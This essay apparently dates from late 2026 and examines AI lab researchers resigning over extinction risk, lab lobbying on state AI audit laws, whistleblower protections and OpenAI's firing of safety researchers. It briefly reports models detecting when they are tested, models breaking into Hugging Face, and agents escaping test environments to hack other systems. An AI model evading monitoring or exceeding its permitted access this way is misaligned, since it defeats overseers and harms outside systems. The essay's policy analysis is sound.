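Some critics said that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only six weeks or was a junior employee. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends him on both points but rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon feared AI long before he joined either company and chose his moment to go public. If so, his resignation is weaker evidence that something he saw inside alarmed him. Coxon, however, told Axios that models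 had become harder to monitor and could now detect when people were testing them. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's decision to join is also harder to explain than his decision to leave, because he would have spent three years helping to build what he already feared.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Colleagues including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with him. Marks wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more replies, including one from Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic and called Coxon's view common among her peers. Five days after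 Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with him much more than he disagreed.

Lambert (2026, *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*) thinks Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of laboratory staff, though perhaps not a majority, share his views. But he also thinks staff, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch, and he considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. If Lambert is right about the atmosphere inside the laboratories, colleagues who agree with Coxon don't each provide independent evidence that his views are correct, though their agreement is still good evidence of what staff believe.

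Marks and Wang both said they were writing in a personal capacity, so their words shouldn't be treated as Anthropic's, but they were still warning the public while working for the company. *Zeteo* asked whether Wang also bore some personal responsibility. She may well have an answer, since someone can believe both that AI is dangerous and that her own work makes it less so, but agreeing that AI is dangerous doesn't by itself answer the question.

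Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. I see no reason to doubt him, but he doesn't face that choice. One percentage point would save 82 million lives in expectation, so almost any decent person would accept. If resigning would cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would still save 82,000 lives in expectation, but it is much harder to say whether he would give up his shares for that. He could also keep the job and donate the money to safety research once he can sell the shares.

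### Safety staff and capability staff

Two earlier resignations came from people whose job was to make AI safer. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026. In a letter to colleagues, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the company. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter for its vagueness and for his plan to study poetry. Sharma didn't name a decision he thought was wrong, so Anthropic had nothing specific to answer.

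Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team within days, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

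By paddo's count, Leike's announcement reached six million people, Sharma's one million and Coxon's 169 million. Coxon's wasn't the most specific of the three, and Lambert attributes its reach largely to timing, since the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's mathematical results had already drawn public attention to AI.

The company may slow down slightly when a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, but if a safety researcher leaves, it may release the same models just as fast with weaker safeguards. A safety researcher who resigns because AI is dangerous therefore needs a stronger justification than a pretraining researcher who does.

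But the two kinds of work overlap. Sharma says in his letter that he helped write one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case can expose a problem and stop a release, but it can also let the company release a model it would otherwise have delayed. Sharma also worked on defences against bioterrorism, which protect the public and make it easier to sell a stronger model. A pretraining researcher who filters out of the training data any instructions for making pathogens is also doing safety work.

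How much a safety researcher's work reduces risk depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have released the model anyway, her safeguards reduce the danger. But if it would have waited for them, finishing them sooner also lets it release the model sooner, so she can't count all of her work as a reduction in risk.

### Reasons to stay and reasons to leave

An employee who stays can object to a decision before it is final, do safety research that requires the newest models, and learn what those models do before the public hears of them. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a further pressure to stay. Benton's friends in safety research feel that they must either leave and make way for less conscientious people or stay and risk taking part in enormous harm.

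Influence is the easiest of these benefits to exaggerate. James Thomson, who worked on Asian policy in the State Department and the White House during the Vietnam War, described an "effectiveness trap" in *The Atlantic* in 1968, in which officials who doubted the war kept quiet to save their influence for a more important decision. Those who spoke up could become official doubters. They felt they had done their duty, and their colleagues felt they had listened to both sides, while the war continued.

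The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the more serious the harm an organisation does to the public, the more convinced its members may become that they have to stay to prevent the worst. An AI safety researcher can easily come to think this way, because every alarming test result seems to show how badly the company needs her. She could check whether she is making a difference by listing the decisions that her presence changed. If the list is still empty after two years, influence is a poor reason to stay, though her research may be a good one.

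A researcher who resigns withholds her labour, which matters most if she is hard to replace. Resigning also makes her warnings more credible, especially if she gives up money, and lets her speak without her employer's approval, though she may still have to keep its secrets. Speaking out from inside is risky too. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. But a researcher can resign from a company only once, and she soon lacks first-hand knowledge of its newest models.

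Benton tried to avoid some of these drawbacks. In late August he left Anthropic's safety team to join the outside evaluator METR. He doubts the public will support a slowdown while nobody outside the companies can see what the newest systems do, and he thinks outside checks would change this. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research at about the same time. An outside evaluator can keep doing safety work without owning shares in the company she is judging, but she usually needs that company's permission to examine its best models.

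### Whether either has changed a company's conduct

The clearest success for protesting staff came at Google in 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Since some protesters stayed and others left, it is hard to say whether staying or leaving had more effect. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Giving up one contract was also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a place at the frontier would be.

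Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation helped change how OpenAI treated former employees. He left in 2024 over its approach to safety and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. That May, after journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it wouldn't take back vested shares. This made it easier for others to speak publicly, but didn't change how OpenAI built its models. Later that month, after Leike resigned, OpenAI's board formed a safety committee that included Sam Altman. Leike's criticism may have prompted this, but OpenAI had already disbanded his team.

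The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to judge. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, and Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the resignation. But lawmakers in New York had called for pacing on 4 September, and Pachocki had written in favour of voluntary slowdowns two days before the resignation. Amodei may already have been writing his essay when Coxon resigned. He also wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, whereas Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models.

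On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model much more powerful than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August, ten days after announcing a pause in some of its training. There is no public sign that either company cancelled a training run because he left. His resignation may have changed what AI leaders were willing to say, which could matter later if it leads to legislation.

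When employees who stay at a lab object successfully, outsiders rarely find out. If a safety researcher persuades her managers to test a model for three more weeks, the public sees the release but doesn't learn that she delayed it. Staying is therefore probably more effective than it looks from the public record, but people who stay can also claim influence that nobody can check. The OpenAI employees who got Altman reinstated in 2023 were still at the company, but they won by threatening to leave. This fits Hirschman's view that managers listen more to people who can credibly threaten to leave.

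## Holding developers to the reasons they give

A man tells his neighbours that he drives to work only because there is no bus. They can't see his motives, but they now know what to expect of him. If a bus service starts, he should take it or give another reason for driving. If the town is still debating one, he shouldn't campaign against it. He may object to a particular route, but then he should be able to name one he would accept, and support it when it comes to a vote.

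The justifications AI companies give commit them in the same way. A company that says it can't stop alone has a reason to want a rule that stops everyone, and outsiders can check whether the company helps to pass one. If it doesn't, the reason it gave was probably a rationalisation, though the reason may still be sound.

| Argument | What a sincere company would do | What outsiders could check | What would show the argument no longer applies |
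|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else will build it anyway | Ask rivals whether they would stop too, and help to bind those who wouldn't | Its offers to rivals and its support for treaties | The others verifiably stop |
| Careful developers should lead | Take precautions that rivals don't, and help a careful rival that gets ahead | Outside tests that compare companies' precautions | Rivals become as careful, or the company drops its precautions to keep up |
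| Safety research needs the strongest models | Publish its findings and let outside researchers inspect its models | What it publishes, and how many outsiders it lets in | Outsiders can do the same research without racing |
| Delay costs lives | Put medical research first, and say how much risk a cure is worth | How much computing power goes to medicine | Safer systems can find the same cures |
| China will get there first | Support chip controls, guard its models against theft and back talks with Beijing | Its lobbying on exports, and security audits | Inspectors confirm that China has slowed, or China falls far behind |
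| No one can stop alone | Support binding rules for everyone | Its letters to lawmakers, political spending and trade associations | A rule binds every serious rival |

The last argument is the easiest to test, because in 2025 and 2026 American lawmakers proposed several binding rules that the companies could support or oppose.

### What the companies told lawmakers

In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models, as the think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. By March 2025 OpenAI was asking the White House to shield developers from state laws.

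California passed the first of those laws, SB 53, that September. An earlier version required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. San Francisco Public Press reported that late amendments removed the audits, cut the fines and narrowed whistleblower protections after technology lobbyists complained. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Meta called the finished law a positive step, but that summer it had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

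The final version of New York's RAISE Act dropped similar provisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the original bill would have required an outside review of each company's safety plan and stopped companies from firing employees who flagged risks.

Illinois kept the audits in its law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It was the first law in the country to require them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, names three trade groups that opposed the law because there were no certified auditors or agreed safety standards yet. One was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members have long included Google and Meta.

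The companies split openly over a clause the Massachusetts Senate passed in July, which would require outside evaluators to assess leading developers' models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days and publish the results. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, quotes Anthropic as calling it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI said the reviews would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks, and asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Google objected that nobody had yet set standards for the tests, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Meta apparently said little in public, but the trade associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) told lawmakers that even a yearly compliance audit raised "significant practical and implementation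 concerns".

### Alex Bores's charge

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused the industry in September of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat outside audits in states including Massachusetts. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI replied that it was preparing safeguards governments didn't yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said "the big issue" was that OpenAI didn't have such a policy yet, and that the company wasn't alone in this. Within days, OpenAI also endorsed the outside audits in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported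 such a federal mandate.

Bores has reason to resent OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, personally backed Leading the Future, a political fund that The Tech Oversight Project (2025) says was spending millions to defeat Bores. But OpenAI's position on Massachusetts is on record, so the charge doesn't depend on his word.

OpenAI did support the audits in Illinois, but those only check whether a company keeps its own published promises, so a company that promised very little could pass easily. The Massachusetts evaluators would judge how dangerous the model is. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that Illinois's audit was like a yearly car inspection, while Massachusetts's would be like taking the engine apart every few months. Checks that frequent may be justified, because if the length of task models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold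 between one yearly audit and the next.

OpenAI has a better argument when it asks for one national standard. A company that says nobody can stop alone should prefer a rule that covers as many rivals as possible. But the Massachusetts clause would also cover OpenAI's main American rivals, so it wouldn't put OpenAI behind them. Federal bills can also remove more protections than they add. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June, members of both parties proposed auditing the leading developers twice a year and freezing state laws about AI development for three years. A company that sincerely wants a federal rule could accept the state one until Congress passes something better. Negotiators in Massachusetts still hadn't agreed in early December, and *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent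 AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that the bill will fail unless both chambers pass it by 5 January.

Anthropic does better on this test, though not perfectly. In 2024 it persuaded California lawmakers to amend an earlier bill, SB 1047, to drop a proposed state office for overseeing frontier models. The model legislation it proposed in 2025 was among the least strict that CSIS compared, and the only one that didn't require protecting AI models from theft. Anthropic has since supported stricter rules, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Its support could be sincere, or it may expect its large safety staff to make the rules easier for it to meet than for its rivals.

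None of these laws would slow developers down. Massachusetts couldn't use its evaluators' findings to halt development. SB 1047 would at least have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. If the companies mean it when they say they can't stop alone, they should ask for a law that could make all of them stop. Dario Amodei's November proposal for a speed limit is the closest to such a law, and the test of Anthropic's sincerity will be whether it lobbies for the proposal as hard as it has for audits.

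### Who can demand an answer

Outsiders also need to be able to find out what a developer is doing and make it change course, and few can do both.

| Who | What they can learn in late 2026 | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| The company's board | What managers report and, under SB 53, concerns that safety staff raise anonymously | A halt, if it has the votes and enough staff stay |
| California | Safety plans, serious incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from models used internally | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
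| New York | Nothing under the RAISE Act until 1 January 2027, then serious incidents within 72 hours | From that date, fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| The European Commission | What its own evaluations of a model find | Limits on sales in the EU, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Courts | Documents that a lawsuit brings out | Damages or orders, usually after the harm |
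| Outside auditors | What a company agrees to show them, until Illinois's audits begin in 2028 | Nothing directly |
| Staff | A good deal about their own work | Nothing alone, though they can report, resign or refuse together |
| The public | What companies publish, sometimes with parts removed | Nothing directly, though people can vote and take their custom elsewhere |

Boards have the most power on paper. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that nine of the 11 directors of its nonprofit foundation also sit on the board of the business the foundation is supposed to control, so they would be supervising themselves.

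SB 53 comes closest to making companies stand by what they say. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. So if a company told the public that a model was safe while its own tests showed serious danger, the attorney general could sue. But a company can change its plan at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore let a company drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February, if it explained why.

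The fines are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European maximum, three per cent of annual revenue, would be about $2 billion at that rate.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depends mainly on whether the models deceived it. The law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test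 counts.

New York's law has nearly the same definitions but shorter deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new state office will be able to demand further reports and that private citizens can't sue under the act.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect AI models, block their sale and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. Blocking sales would also do little to deter a company that keeps its best model for internal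 use.

### The right to warn

When a company keeps its most dangerous model to itself, its employees may be the only people who know what the model can do. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because these laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

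The letter asked companies to make four promises. They would not use contracts or vested shares to stop people criticising them over risks. They would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. They would let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after every other channel had failed.

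SB 53 provides part of this. Large developers must give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. Staff whose job involves serious safety incidents may also warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the warning contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning.

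LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds large gaps in this protection. SB 53 leaves out contractors, although companies often hire them to test models, and it is unclear how many employees count as safety staff. An employee who expects a model to kill 40 people can't report that as a catastrophic risk, because the threshold is more than 50 deaths. Even a successful report may achieve little, since no agency clearly has the power to make a company that hasn't broken the law change course. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages. New York's law contains no whistleblower protection.

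### OpenAI's three dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026 tested these protections. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies denying the accusation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak".

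Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak, one of the three, said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job and nobody gave him further details. Balesni, another of the three, had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

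Both sides may be partly right. OpenAI could have a reasonable confidentiality rule, and the researchers could have broken it while doing work that required them to judge what an investigator needed to know. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy and the messages, and know how OpenAI had treated people who shared similar material with a customer or supplier. OpenAI hasn't published any of this, perhaps for legitimate privacy reasons.

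But the dismissals can discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators, whichever account is right. An employee who doesn't know exactly what her colleagues did wrong is safest saying as little as possible. The evaluators then learn less, because they often depend on staff to tell them where to look.

SB 53 might not help the three researchers even if their account is accurate. It protects warnings to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is none of these. The law left out the independent expert organisation that the 2024 letter asked for. LawAI notes that the law doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation either, so a company could stop working with one whose report it disliked.

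### William Saunders's principles

William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, spent three years at OpenAI trying to work out how people could control AI smarter than themselves. After resigning, he set out eight principles for people in his position.

 

Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, asks people who take part in a race to:

1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for their decisions.
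2. Impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater.
3. Write down when they would stop racing, and how.
4. Keep checking how close the race really is.
5. Weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives, such as negotiation.
7. Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when they can't uphold their own principles.

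He prefers principles to case-by-case calculation because a person inside a company may be biased or misinformed, and good principles limit the damage if she is wrong. He defines a race as doing something that would otherwise be bad because it helps you win and because you think your victory would be better for the world. Most of the arguments in the table of commitments fit that definition.

A laboratory could follow the third principle without shutting down. Saunders suggests that it could stop making its models more capable and work on making the existing ones reliable. On the second principle, he thinks that even a one-in-1,000 chance of doom is probably too high. Evan Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times higher. Saunders also ranks the evidence a company might offer for safety, from mathematical proof at the top to "vibes" at the bottom. Patching one dangerous behaviour without explaining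 it ranks near the bottom, because nobody then knows how many similar problems remain.

Saunders first suggested that the benefits might need to be ten times the harms. One reader objected that honest companies would then never act, leaving the field to careless ones. Saunders replaced the ratio with a requirement of something like 95% confidence that an action does more good than harm.

His principles grew out of an argument at OpenAI over its Preparedness Framework. The first draft didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated a "critical" danger, and a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such models unless it first reduced the risk. But the chief executive still decided whether the risk was low enough, and could overrule the safety advisers. When OpenAI began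 to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 despite its critical rating, it may have kept its promise, but the public had to rely largely on OpenAI's own judgement that it had.

### Asking the public

Saunders's first principle leads him to demand public consent. At a minimum, he wants people without money or power at stake to take part in decisions that could cause a disaster. Ideally, he would also involve the public and people outside the United States.

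The practical substitute for everyone's consent is authorisation by elected governments, which is how countries decide how much risk a nuclear reactor may impose on its neighbours. If each person had a veto, one refusal would block any technology, including a safe one. Nor can a company assume that people would agree if they understood the benefits, because it would be answering on their behalf. Government authorisation is still imperfect, because people in Nigeria or Brazil have no say in American law but would die in the same catastrophe.

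Another objection is that public debate can be confused, and that a company which tries to satisfy everyone will say nothing of substance. A small group of trusted outsiders who examine its decisions closely and publish their findings might hold it to account better. Saunders conceded that he may have been too idealistic, but asked whether the companies were trying to involve more people at all.

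Experts sometimes have to act before institutions can, and even legislators accept this. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) says that AI will probably advance faster than governments can respond, and that the laboratories have a "moral responsibility to take extraordinary action". If a company's model finds a flaw in the software that runs hospitals, the company should help repair it at once rather than wait for a vote.

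But the lawmakers were asking the companies to slow down, and a company that slows down too early can speed up again, whereas it may never be able to undo the launch of a system it can't control. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient without consent if waiting would kill him, but she does only what can't wait, and she answers for it afterwards. AI companies can't rely on the same exception, because the public can be asked for consent and nobody would be left to hold the companies to account after an extinction.

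Companies could also consult people before an emergency arises. Saunders suggests asking them about hypothetical situations, which needn't reveal any secrets. OpenAI, for example, could ask Congress now what evidence the company should need before letting an AI system design its successor without human help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so lawmakers would have more than a year to answer.
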